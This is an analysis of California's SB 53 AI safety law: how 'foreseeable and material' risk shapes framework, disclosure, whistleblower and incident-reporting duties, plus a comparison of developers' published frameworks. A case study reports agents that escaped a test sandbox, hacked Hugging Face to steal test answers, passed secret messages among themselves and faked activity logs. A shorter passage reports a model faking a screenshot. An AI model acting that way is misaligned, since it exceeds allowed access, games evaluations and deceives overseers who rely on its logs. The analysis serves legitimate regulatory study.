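The qualifier matters less once a company has made a specific commitment. A large developer that violates its own framework faces a civil penalty, and the Attorney General need not prove that the violation created a material risk. If a framework promises an outside review of every new model's hacking ability, skipping the review is a violation even if the model has little coding ability. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes the act for relying on transparency, but accepts that it holds developers "legally accountable to their own commitments".

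Brookings makes the stronger claim that the catastrophic risk standard creates "a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate". However, the act mentions due care only in its findings. A court would also have to decide what "material" means before it could apply the standard. It could much more easily decide whether a company ran a test it had promised to run.

### Does "could pose" lower the bar?

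Some of the framework duties use softer wording than the definition. The thresholds must help a company identify models with capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk". The safeguards must address "the potential for catastrophic risks", and the provision on outside assessors also refers to that potential.

These phrases could matter when a company is unsure of its estimate. For example, a company might treat a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 as the lowest material risk. It thinks the chance that its new model will contribute to a deadly epidemic is probably 1 in 50,000, but that there is a one-in-five chance the true figure is 1 in 5,000. The weighted average is about 1 in 18,000, so on the company's best estimate the model does not pose a material risk. But the model *could* pose one, so the company's thresholds should cover it.

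The softer wording, "could pose", does not remove the qualifier, because the risk must still be a "catastrophic risk". On this reading, a developer has to consider the plausible range of estimates, not just the middle one. Since forecasts of epidemic risk can differ 200-fold, many more models might count. This company could still leave the model out if even the most pessimistic credible estimate were one in a million.

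"Could pose" also affects whether a developer may count its safeguards as reducing the risk. Under the act, the developer first assesses capabilities and then applies safeguards "based on the results". It can hardly rely on its safeguards to avoid the assessment that determines which ones it needs, so the relevant danger at this first step seems to be the inherent risk, before safeguards.

A developer could argue that the drafters used these phrases too carelessly for them to have separate meanings. Finding (o) refers to capabilities that "could pose potential catastrophic risk", where "could", "potential" and "risk" all express the same uncertainty. The act also describes the internal-use assessments as "of catastrophic risk" in the duty to send summaries, but as "of the potential for catastrophic risk" in the instruction to Cal OES to set up a reporting channel. The Cal OES web page uses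 both phrases.

If the two phrases are interchangeable, the developer could argue that "potential for" adds nothing. The Attorney General could respond that every assessment of catastrophic risk includes assessing whether there is one. The Attorney General has the better argument, since nobody can tell whether a risk is material before assessing it, and the act calls for liberal construction. Even under that reading, each company chooses its own capability thresholds.

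### What if there is no assessment of internal use?

The main disclosure about the risks of a model that a company never releases is a confidential summary. A large developer must send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its models, normally every three months. Its framework must also cover the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) connects this requirement to growing concern about AI systems that evade their controls.

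The act requires companies to periodically send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a company that assessed its internal use and found nothing alarming still owes a summary. The Carnegie Endowment describes this duty as sending "an assessment of any catastrophic risks", which changes its meaning, because a company that found no catastrophic risk would then have nothing to send.

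It is less clear what a company must file if it has made no assessment. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes quarterly filings "even when nothing has changed" and raises the concern that they will become a formality. The statute's text better supports a narrower duty, because a summary of "any assessment" most naturally means a summary of whatever assessments exist, and a company with none would have nothing to summarize.

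A company still cannot avoid assessments altogether. Its framework must describe how it approaches assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use, and the company must follow it. If the framework requires an assessment every quarter, skipping one is a violation. If it requires one only when staff begin to use a new model extensively, some quarters may pass without any. The act sets a schedule only for the summaries, so how often a company assesses its internal use depends on its framework. A careful company would tell Cal OES when it had made no assessment, since the agency otherwise could not tell whether there was nothing to summarize or the company had missed a deadline.

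Outsiders will have little chance to check any of this. According to the Assembly committee, the late amendments removed internal-use assessments from the public disclosure requirements. Cal OES must limit access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the public records law. The act expressly allows Cal OES to pass incident reports and employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor and other authorities, but it has no such provision for the summaries. The agency's annual public-safety report will cover only incidents. If a company decides that a risk from internal use is immaterial and includes its reasons in the summary, a few officials may be the only people outside the company who ever read them.

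### When is a statement about catastrophic risk false?

SB 53 bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. A large developer also must not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. The ban is not limited to the documents the act requires, so it seems to cover blog posts, interviews and testimony too.

Some statements would be easy to prove false without settling what "material" means. For example, a company might say it ran 500 tests for biological misuse when its records show 50. The ban should apply even if the company argues that the danger was too small to be a catastrophic risk, because the ban also covers statements about *managing* catastrophic risk, and testing for a danger is part of managing it.

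The claim "Our model poses no catastrophic risk" is much harder to disprove, because its truth could depend on how the act is read. The Attorney General would have to show that a foreseeable and material risk existed. The company could reply that it understood "material" to mean a yearly chance above 1 in 1,000, and no court has adopted a lower figure.

As long as the meaning of "material" is unsettled, it is hard to prove that a company's statement was false. SB 53 also has an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, which the Assembly committee lists among the amendments that narrowed the bill. A company that honestly adopts a plausible reading of "material" has a good claim to this exception, even if its reading turns out to be wrong.

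The state's best evidence would probably be a contradiction between a company's internal documents and its public statements. If a company treated a 1 in 10,000 chance as material in an internal memo and estimated the risk at 1 in 5,000, its public denial of any material risk would be hard to defend as honest. The Attorney General could also rely on the word "misleading", because a company that publishes a reassuring test result and omits an alarming one may mislead the public without stating anything false.

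A claim to have followed a framework can be hard to disprove too. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, and the group said that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI said the group had misinterpreted the framework, but it also called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report it published with the model. The dispute depended on how to read OpenAI's own framework, not on the probability of a catastrophe. SB 53 has no rule that ambiguities in a framework count against the company that wrote it.

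The state can also challenge a safety claim under other laws, because SB 53 preserves the rights and remedies they provide. In November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims. A public nuisance claim, which is much older than SB 53, does not require a catastrophic risk as the act defines one.

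### What must a whistleblower believe?

SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer must not retaliate against them for reporting a problem to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues. The protection applies if the employee has "reasonable cause to believe" either that the developer has violated the act's disclosure rules or that a catastrophic risk from its activities has created a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety.

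The second option adds a further test to the definition of catastrophic risk. "Substantial" appears to require more than "material", though nobody has explained how much more. The reference to public health or safety may also exclude some property damage. For example, a model about to destroy $2 billion of bank records might pose a catastrophic risk without endangering anyone's health or safety.

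Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, argues that employees would have to show that a risk is foreseeable and material, and that a good-faith concern would not be enough. By contrast, Luskin notes that the Dodd-Frank Act, a federal financial regulation law, protects whistleblowers without any monetary threshold. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which supported an early draft of SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that an employee would need "a crystal ball".

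These criticisms are partly right, but reasonable cause requires less than proof that a catastrophic risk exists. The lack of a definition may even help employees in court. If nobody knows when a risk becomes material, a judge would have difficulty calling an employee unreasonable for thinking that a worrying test result showed a material risk. This offers limited comfort to an employee deciding whether to speak up, because the judge would rule only after the company had retaliated.

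Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that the law's protection for employees would apply "before or after" harm, and the text supports him. The newspaper also reports that the law mostly protects employees after harm has occurred, because three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require it. But the list of incidents determines which employees the law covers, not what they may report. Someone whose job is to prevent a loss of control is covered before any loss of control happens, and can report a danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

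Employees can instead report a violation, which avoids most of the stacked standard. An engineer who learns that her company skipped a test its framework promised needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the rules, and doesn't have to judge whether 50 people might die. Luskin mentions this protection, and the newspaper's comparison table lists violations of law as reportable. Employees outside safety roles can also report violations under section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, an older whistleblower law that SB 53 leaves in place.

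An employee whose company has kept all its promises has no violation to report, so she must meet the stacked standard. For example, a biologist might believe that the tests in her company's framework are far too easy, even though the company ran every one and published the results accurately. Warnings about most dangers from a company's smaller models must also meet that standard, because the disclosure rules cover only frontier models. The critics are therefore right about the warnings a transparency law most needs, which are about dangers that a company's framework fails to address.

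Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting process, which employees can use on the basis of a good-faith belief. But the ban on retaliation requires reasonable cause even for internal reports. If the company identifies an employee who reported in good faith but without reasonable cause, this section may not protect them.

If an employee had reasonable cause for her report and shows that it probably contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons even without the report. That burden is hard to meet, so companies would have good reason to dispute whether she had reasonable cause.

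Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower protections to the San Francisco Public Press. Gandhi said that more people would use the protections unfairly if too many had access to them, and that AI companies had legitimate concerns about trade secrets. These arguments support limiting who may report and to whom, as the act does, more strongly than they support requiring a danger to be both "material" and "substantial" before a safety specialist may safely report it to the Attorney General.

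| Duty or protection | Trigger | Role of "foreseeable and material" |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Being a large frontier developer | Affects the contents, not the duty to publish |
| Follow the framework | Having published it | Usually none if the commitment is specific |
| Publish a transparency report | Deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | None for basic information; affects the risk summaries that large developers add |
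| Send internal-use summaries to Cal OES | A large developer's assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Defines the subject of the assessment, but the company need not have found such a risk |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements | A statement about catastrophic risk or its management | Often decisive for a denial of risk; rarely for a false claim about tests |
| Protect employees who report a danger | Reasonable cause to believe in a specific and substantial danger | The employee must reasonably believe that the risk qualifies |
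| Protect employees who report a violation | Reasonable cause to believe that the developer violated the disclosure rules | Usually none, unless the violation is a false denial of risk |

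## What must be reported when something goes wrong?

A frontier developer must report an event to the state only if it is a critical safety incident. In AGORA's copy of the act, the definition lists four kinds of incident. Two of them mention catastrophic risk, and the qualifier "foreseeable and material" affects only those two.

| Kind of critical safety incident | Harm required | Role of the qualifier |
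|---|---|---|
| Somebody accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without authorization | Death or bodily injury | None |
| A catastrophic risk comes true | Harm, apparently above the severity floor | The risk must have been foreseeable and material |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | None |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior | None | The deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

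A developer must report stolen weights or loss of control only if someone is injured as a result, but one minor injury is enough. If a foreign spy agency copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to tell Cal OES unless the theft led to an injury.

The developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour rule applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control and starts breaking into a hospital's network. The escape is not a critical safety incident until someone is injured, so the 24-hour rule would apply before then only if the model had also deceived its developer in the way the last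 row describes.

The 15 days run from "discovering the critical safety incident", which could mean learning what happened or realizing that it qualifies as such an incident. On the second reading, a slow investigation postpones the deadline. In finding (m), the Legislature calls "timely reporting" essential, so the 15 days should probably start once the developer knows the basic facts. The report can be brief. It includes the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. The developer may amend it later.

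### A disaster that nobody foresaw

The second row of the table paraphrases the act's phrase "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". "Materialization" here means that the danger came true, not that the risk was material. The act defines a catastrophic risk as foreseeable and material, so a danger that nobody could have foreseen doesn't qualify. Read literally, the phrase doesn't cover harm from such a danger.

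Developers would have to report some disasters even if nobody had foreseen them. The power-grid blackout in the earlier example, which killed 60 people, would be reportable as a loss of control causing death. If the blackout had instead destroyed $2 billion of property and injured nobody, the duty to report would depend on whether the risk had been foreseeable and material. The same test would apply if a model, through a weakness that no researcher had imagined, helped a terrorist make a nerve agent that killed 60 people. Nobody would have stolen the weights, and the developer could say it never lost control of the model.

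It would be odd to excuse developers from reporting unexpected disasters, since those are the ones the state most needs to hear about. The Attorney General could argue that the phrase simply means "a catastrophe of a listed kind", but courts normally apply a statutory definition wherever the defined term appears. The Attorney General would do better to accept the definition and rely on the negligence cases, which require only the general kind of harm to be foreseeable. A nerve agent attack carried out with a model's help is foreseeable in that sense even if the particular weakness that allowed it was not, so few disasters would be exempt from reporting.

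The disaster would also be evidence that the risk had been material. Suppose an assessor was 90% sure that the yearly chance of such an attack was 1 in 1,000,000 and thought there was a 10% chance that it was 1 in 1,000. If an attack then happened within a year, the higher figure would be about 99% likely to be right under Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating probabilities. The disaster wouldn't be evidence of foreseeability in the same way, because foreseeability depends on what people could have known beforehand.

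The severity floor leaves a larger gap than the qualifier does. If the nerve agent killed ten people and injured no one else, the risk of more than 50 casualties would not have materialized, however foreseeable it was. No other row of the table covers this case, so the developer apparently would not have to report its model's role in the deaths.

### How can a threshold increase?

The deception clause, in the last row of the table, raises a different problem because it refers to "materially increased catastrophic risk". That phrase treats catastrophic risk as a quantity that can go up or down, but under the definition a danger either is a catastrophic risk or isn't.

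Suppose a court decided that a risk is material if its yearly chance is at least 1 in 10,000. The clause could then have three meanings:

- On the narrowest reading, the risk must already have been above the line. A rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500 would count.
- On a middle reading, the risk must be above the line afterwards and higher than before. A rise from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 5,000 would count too.
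- On the broadest reading, any material rise in the danger is enough, even one from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 50,000.

The narrowest reading is hard to defend, because it would exclude a model that seemed safe until it started deceiving its developer. The middle reading fits the text best, since it gives effect to both the definition and the word "increased". The broadest reading would catch more early warnings, and the act's instruction to construe its terms liberally supports that reading. But a court would have to set aside part of the definition to adopt it.

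The clause also doesn't specify a baseline. A model's weights don't change when it deceives its developer, so in one sense the risk hasn't changed. The word "demonstrates" suggests that the deception must reveal a higher risk than the developer had thought. But that creates a strange incentive, because a developer that had already rated the risk as high could say that the deception revealed nothing new.

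The bill's July 2025 version had no such test and made any deception of this kind reportable, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. There was a case for some filter, because models also deceive people in trivial ways and few officials would want a report each time. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) mentions an experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which a model that was supposed to update a web app took a screenshot of a fake version instead.

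But the filter the drafters chose affects the only part of the definition that doesn't require harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the deception clause determines whether an event is reportable before it has hurt anyone.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models ran as agents, which can carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. OpenAI had switched off the safety filters that normally block cyberattacks and had confined the agents to an isolated environment without internet access. The agents escaped, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. As far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, no human told them to do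 this.

The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions by the agents between July 9 and July 13. The agents also got into accounts on several other online services. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI had linked it to its own test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible.

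The known harm was modest. Nobody was injured, and Arnold and Llerena describe the monetary harm as limited. John Lindsay of OpenAI told the Assembly on August 10 that the company had found no evidence of broad access to Hugging Face's customer data.

At the same hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked Jonathan Snow, who runs the homeland security division of Cal OES, whether any reports had come in under SB 53. Without answering yes or no, Snow said his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents, but that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold", according to the CalMatters transcript. He had already told legislators that the state knew of the incidents through voluntary disclosure. He also said his office was reviewing the thresholds.

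Snow did not specify which requirement was missing. Bauer-Kahan replied by listing the thresholds for computing and revenue, 50 people and $1 billion, but did not mention the deception clause. The background paper also omits it, describing reportable incidents as those that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. Both accounts make the case look simple because they leave out the only category of incident that could cover an attack with no injuries.

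Bauer-Kahan also criticized the act for "gaping holes", telling OpenAI and Anthropic that a loss of control would have to be reasonably foreseeable to cause catastrophic harm. This confuses two kinds of incident, since a loss of control that injures one person is reportable even if nobody could have foreseen it. She was right, however, that a serious cyberattack can fall short of every threshold.

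Snow's answer is the state's public position, but a court could disagree with Cal OES. Only the Attorney General, who is investigating the hack, can sue over a missing report.

### Was OpenAI required to report the break-in?

In July, Arnold and Llerena ruled out the three kinds of incident that require harm. They then divided the deception clause into three elements and found each uncertain.

Their first element requires the model to use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which might count. But deception is hard to define for an AI system, and the agents may just have used every available means to solve the task. Arnold and Llerena noted that public reports did not establish whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.

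Later evidence strengthened the case for this element. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, published an investigation conducted with access from OpenAI. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Faking a log looks much more like deceiving a developer than taking a shortcut does, though a lawyer for OpenAI could still argue that the agents did it to cheat on the test rather than to evade monitoring. Before this report came out, Snow had told the Assembly that the threshold was not met.

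The deception must also occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reads this as excluding the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly and consider the element arguably met, since OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a controlled setting, not to see whether agents would deceive the company and attack an outsider. The narrower reading is better because "this behavior" refers to the deception, not the hacking that the test was designed to measure.

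Arnold and Llerena thought the last element, materially increased catastrophic risk, was the hardest to satisfy. Autonomous hacking makes an AI system potentially more dangerous, but so do most improvements in ability. The break-in caused limited financial harm and no injuries, so they considered it far from the mass casualties or huge losses the act is about.

There is also a good argument that the incident met the deception clause. The definition of catastrophic risk lists autonomous cyberattacks and evasion of a developer's control, and the agents did both. The damage was small, but the clause doesn't require any. If a plane lands safely after both engines fail, the failure still shows that the plane was more dangerous than its maker believed. OpenAI's own witness told the Assembly that the incident was a real-world example of AI carrying out an attack from end to end without human help.

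Whether this argument succeeds depends on which meaning a court gives to "increased". Suppose OpenAI had estimated the yearly chance of such an escape at 1% and raised its estimate to 20% afterwards. If one escape in 10,000 leads to a catastrophe, the estimated yearly risk of catastrophe would have gone from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 50,000. That is a 20-fold rise, but the risk would still be below a cut-off of 1 in 10,000. OpenAI would have had to report the break-in only if the clause covers rises that stay below the cut-off.

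Lindsay pointed out that the test had conditions, including reduced safeguards, that do not apply in normal deployment. This is a weak defense under SB 53, because the definition of catastrophic risk covers development and internal use as well as deployment. OpenAI could more plausibly argue that the deception itself must demonstrate the increased risk, and that evidence of hacking skill is not enough. But agents that can falsify their logs are harder to stop, which makes a worse attack more likely.

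The break-in probably demonstrated a materially greater danger. It is less clear whether that danger was a catastrophic risk as the act defines it, and outsiders don't have the information to settle that. Arnold and Llerena object to this feature of the law in particular. Reporting is supposed to give officials the facts they need to judge an event, but under this law somebody must know those facts before a report is due.

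### The qualifier or the injury requirements?

Comparing the enacted law with the July 2025 version helps separate the effect of "foreseeable and material" from that of the injury requirements. In the July version, a loss of control counted as a reportable incident if it caused death, injury or any amount of damage to "rights in money or property". Unauthorized access to model weights counted even if it caused no harm.

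The final version dropped property damage from the loss-of-control provision and limited the reporting of stolen weights to cases involving injury or death. In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed this change among several that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. CalMatters reported that Wiener told the committee the amendments followed intensive work with stakeholders, including the Newsom administration.

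| Change to the enacted law | Would OpenAI have had to report the break-in? |
|---|---|
| None | Doubtful |
| Delete "foreseeable and material" from the definition of catastrophic risk | Somewhat likelier, but the deception would still have to demonstrate a material rise in the danger |
| Keep the qualifier, but count any loss of control that damages property | Probably, if the break-in was a loss of control and cost Hugging Face anything |
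| Keep the qualifier, but require only deception, with no test of increased risk | Probably, given the faked logs |

The break-in was therefore excluded from the list more because of the injury requirements than because of the qualifier. Nobody was hurt, so the loss-of-control provision would not have applied even without the qualifier. The qualifier affected only the deception clause, where it made a difficult test harder to meet.

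Even if property damage had been restored, the act would still not have defined "loss of control". Lindsay told the Assembly that the term has both technical and legal meanings. OpenAI considers, among other things, whether a model was pursuing the goal it was given and whether humans could contain it. Lindsay declined to classify the incident until the company had finished its investigation.

The qualifier mattered even less in Anthropic's similar cases. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of real organizations. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the Assembly that the models had not broken out of anything. She said somebody had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet, and the models treated the real systems as part of the exercise. By her account, the models did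 not deceive Anthropic, so the deception clause would not apply whatever "catastrophic risk" means. One of the models was also not a frontier model, and SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving such models.

### Proposals to widen reporting

Hugging Face's chief executive called on August 3 for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On August 21, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for potentially serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI's definition of these incidents would include conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information.

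That wording would cover the attack on Hugging Face. The wording does not mention a casualty figure or foreseeable or material risk, and "could" means that an attempt might be enough. But OpenAI mainly asked for monitoring and stronger security during development, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, describes as going beyond reporting. Unless the Legislature also changed the definition of a critical safety incident, a developer might have to monitor for such conduct without having to report it to Cal OES.

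OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new rules could protect OpenAI by raising costs for smaller competitors, but that they might also be necessary. The cost objection applies mainly to monitoring and security, because a short report costs little to file.

Wiener's spokesperson did not respond when Politico asked about OpenAI's request, according to The Next Web. Wiener told KQED in July that SB 53 was still a strong law but the work was not done. In September he told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident because the state had several ways to trigger that bill. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make AI companies report "every cybersecurity incident".

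That aim is reasonable, but a narrower rule than "every cybersecurity incident" could still have covered this incident. Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report stolen weights and loss of control even when no harm follows. They would also include events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or expose security failures. A developer could apply these tests by looking at what happened and what it revealed, without first estimating the chance of 51 casualties. Some of these tests are vague too, and Arnold and Llerena would let an agency refine them by regulation.

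They also want more detailed reports. A date and a short statement would not show how hard it was to escape OpenAI's test environment, how long the company took to notice, or whether it had seen earlier warning signs. Voluntary disclosure did not fully answer these questions either. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood Research agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards had worked, and to examine only June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May.

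Other laws offer only partial models. Sidhu and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act counts serious harm to property or the environment as a "serious incident", without SB 53's $1 billion minimum, but that it too mainly covers harm that has already happened. New York adopted California's definition, as did Illinois according to Arnold and Llerena, so both states' laws have the same gaps. Older high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent in AI.

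A wider rule would bring Cal OES more reports, including many about minor events. Arnold and Llerena suggest asking for little information about a broad range of incidents and making heavier demands only for the worst. They would also allow more time to report events that don't need an emergency response. In November, *Trust but Verify* still listed how to triage incident information among California's open design choices, and said the state would need to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

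## How do developers' published frameworks draw the line?

There is no official interpretation of "material", so the closest thing to a working definition is in the frameworks that SB 53 requires large developers to publish. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI each have one, and all but Anthropic published their latest version between April and June 2026.

### Five companies, several definitions

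OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, released on May 28, 2026, is the company's official framework under SB 53 and also serves as a summary for the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI. It repeats the law's qualifier and applies to "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", including risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident.

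OpenAI's wording leaves out serious injuries. An attack that blinded 200 people and killed nobody would meet SB 53's severity threshold but not OpenAI's. The omission probably has no legal effect, because the figures follow the word "including" and OpenAI states elsewhere in the document that it covers catastrophic risks under the act.

OpenAI also uses an older document, the *Preparedness Framework*, to decide whether models are safe to release. The April 2025 version defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Even 2,000 casualties would be 40 times SB 53's figure, and $200 billion would be 200 times its property threshold. When OpenAI (2026) announced its newer document, it still called the *Preparedness Framework* "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

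OpenAI acknowledges that the Preparedness Framework "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk" because it is meant to advance the science of risk management and reflect the company's evolving practices. That is a reason to keep two documents, but it doesn't explain why one of them sets the level at thousands of casualties.

The gap would matter if OpenAI used the higher level to decide which dangers to test for. According to OpenAI's announcement, the new framework applies relevant parts of the older approach. Its risk tiers describe abilities rather than death tolls, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had 60 deaths or 6,000 in mind when it set them.

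Anthropic also keeps two documents, and it explains the difference more clearly. It published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and uses it to comply with SB 53. Its older policy is voluntary and reflects what the company considers best practice, even where that differs from the law. The current version of this older policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4 (2026), took effect on July 8. In a footnote, it reserves "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. Anthropic adds that it deals with the specific thresholds in laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. If Anthropic says that a model's catastrophic risk is low, it could therefore mean very different things depending on which document it relies on.

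The two documents also cover different dangers, and the compliance framework is broader in some respects. The voluntary policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. In an overview from July 23, 2026, Anthropic lists cyberattacks, radiological and nuclear threats, and harmful manipulation among the compliance framework's subjects.

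SB 53's duty to follow a published framework applies to Anthropic's compliance framework, so its voluntary policy is probably not enforceable in the same way. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it separated its own plans from industry-wide recommendations, which it said it could not commit to following alone. The act's duty to justify material changes probably did not apply to that rewrite, but its ban on misleading statements could still cover what Anthropic says about the policy.

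*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version, contrasts Google's single document with the separate compliance frameworks at Anthropic and OpenAI. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 17, 2026) does not repeat SB 53's definition or quantify harm. It distinguishes "significant" from "severe" harm without stating the boundary between them, so an attack that killed 60 people could be either. It uses both adjectives from SB 53's phrase "foreseeable and material risk" but does not define them. Google sets its main thresholds by analyzing the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm, and a lower threshold for weapons refers to a "material risk" of attacks.

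xAI has moved away from the statute. In its framework of December 31, 2025, xAI (2025) said that it complied with SB 53 and that the risks it covered included catastrophic risk as the act defines it. The version in effect since June 30, 2026 never names California's law or uses the term "catastrophic risk". Instead, xAI (2026) writes about "systemic risk", a term from the EU's rules, and leaves readers to work out which systemic risks would be catastrophic in California.

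Meta starts from a list of outcomes it wants to prevent. The second version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, from April 8, 2026, defines a catastrophic outcome as one with "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible harmful effects". The outcomes it lists for hacking involve "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss", again without a figure. Meta seems to have written parts of the document with SB 53 in mind. For example, it plans to let employees report a "specific and substantial danger" arising from catastrophic risk, and the act's whistleblower section uses the same quoted phrase.

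| Document | Date | Use of SB 53's definition | Size of harm | What makes a risk count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, compliance framework | December 2025 | Addresses it, according to Anthropic | The act's thresholds, according to Anthropic | Tiers of capability |
| Anthropic, voluntary policy | July 8, 2026 | Deliberately not used | Existential threats or global destabilization | Capability and usage thresholds |
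| Google | April 17, 2026 | Not repeated | "Significant" or "severe", with no figure | Capability thresholds, then a judgment about safeguards |
| Meta | April 8, 2026 | Replaced by Meta's own criteria | "Large scale" and "devastating", with no figure | Four filters, then a substantial contribution to a threat scenario |
| OpenAI, legal framework | May 28, 2026 | Mostly repeated, without serious injuries | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion | Tiers of capability |
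| xAI | June 30, 2026 | Not mentioned | "Severe" or "large scale", with no figure | Unspecified criteria for acceptable risk |

### Filters that the act does not contain

Meta includes an outcome in its framework only if the outcome passes four filters:

- It is plausible, which means that Meta can identify a causal pathway to it and define a threat scenario to simulate.
- It is catastrophic.
- It is "net new", so nobody could bring it about at the same scale, at the same cost or with the same kind of attacker without general-purpose AI.
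- It is instantaneous or irremediable, which means that people feel the effects immediately or have no feasible way to repair them.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar list. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* gives five criteria: plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. A capability has to meet all five. OpenAI did not carry this list over into its SB 53 framework.

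Meta's plausibility filter resembles SB 53's "foreseeable" requirement but is stricter, because people can foresee a danger before anyone knows how to simulate it. Meta accepts this and keeps a separate group of potential catastrophic risks that need more research before it can measure them.

The "net new" filter has no equivalent in SB 53. Suppose terrorist groups with modest skills can already make a certain nerve agent for $100,000, but most that try fail. A model that doubled their success rate without changing the cost might not create a "net new" outcome, because each successful attack would look like one that was already possible. The model could still materially contribute to the deaths. SB 53 does exclude information publicly accessible from other sources, but that exclusion is much narrower.

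The filter for instantaneous or irremediable harm could also exclude harm that SB 53 covers. For example, an AI system acting on its own might gradually damage $2 billion of factory equipment over three weeks, and the owners might be able to replace all of it. SB 53's definition does not require damage to be sudden or permanent. Meta says it handles harms that fail a filter through safety processes outside this framework.

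Google has no such list, but it compares its models with those of other companies. It reasons that releasing a model probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. However, its capability thresholds for misuse measure the extra harm compared with a world without generative AI. A Google model could therefore cross a threshold and still be approved for release because rival models are equally dangerous. If every developer reasoned this way, each could conclude that its own model added little risk, even if the total risk had become large.

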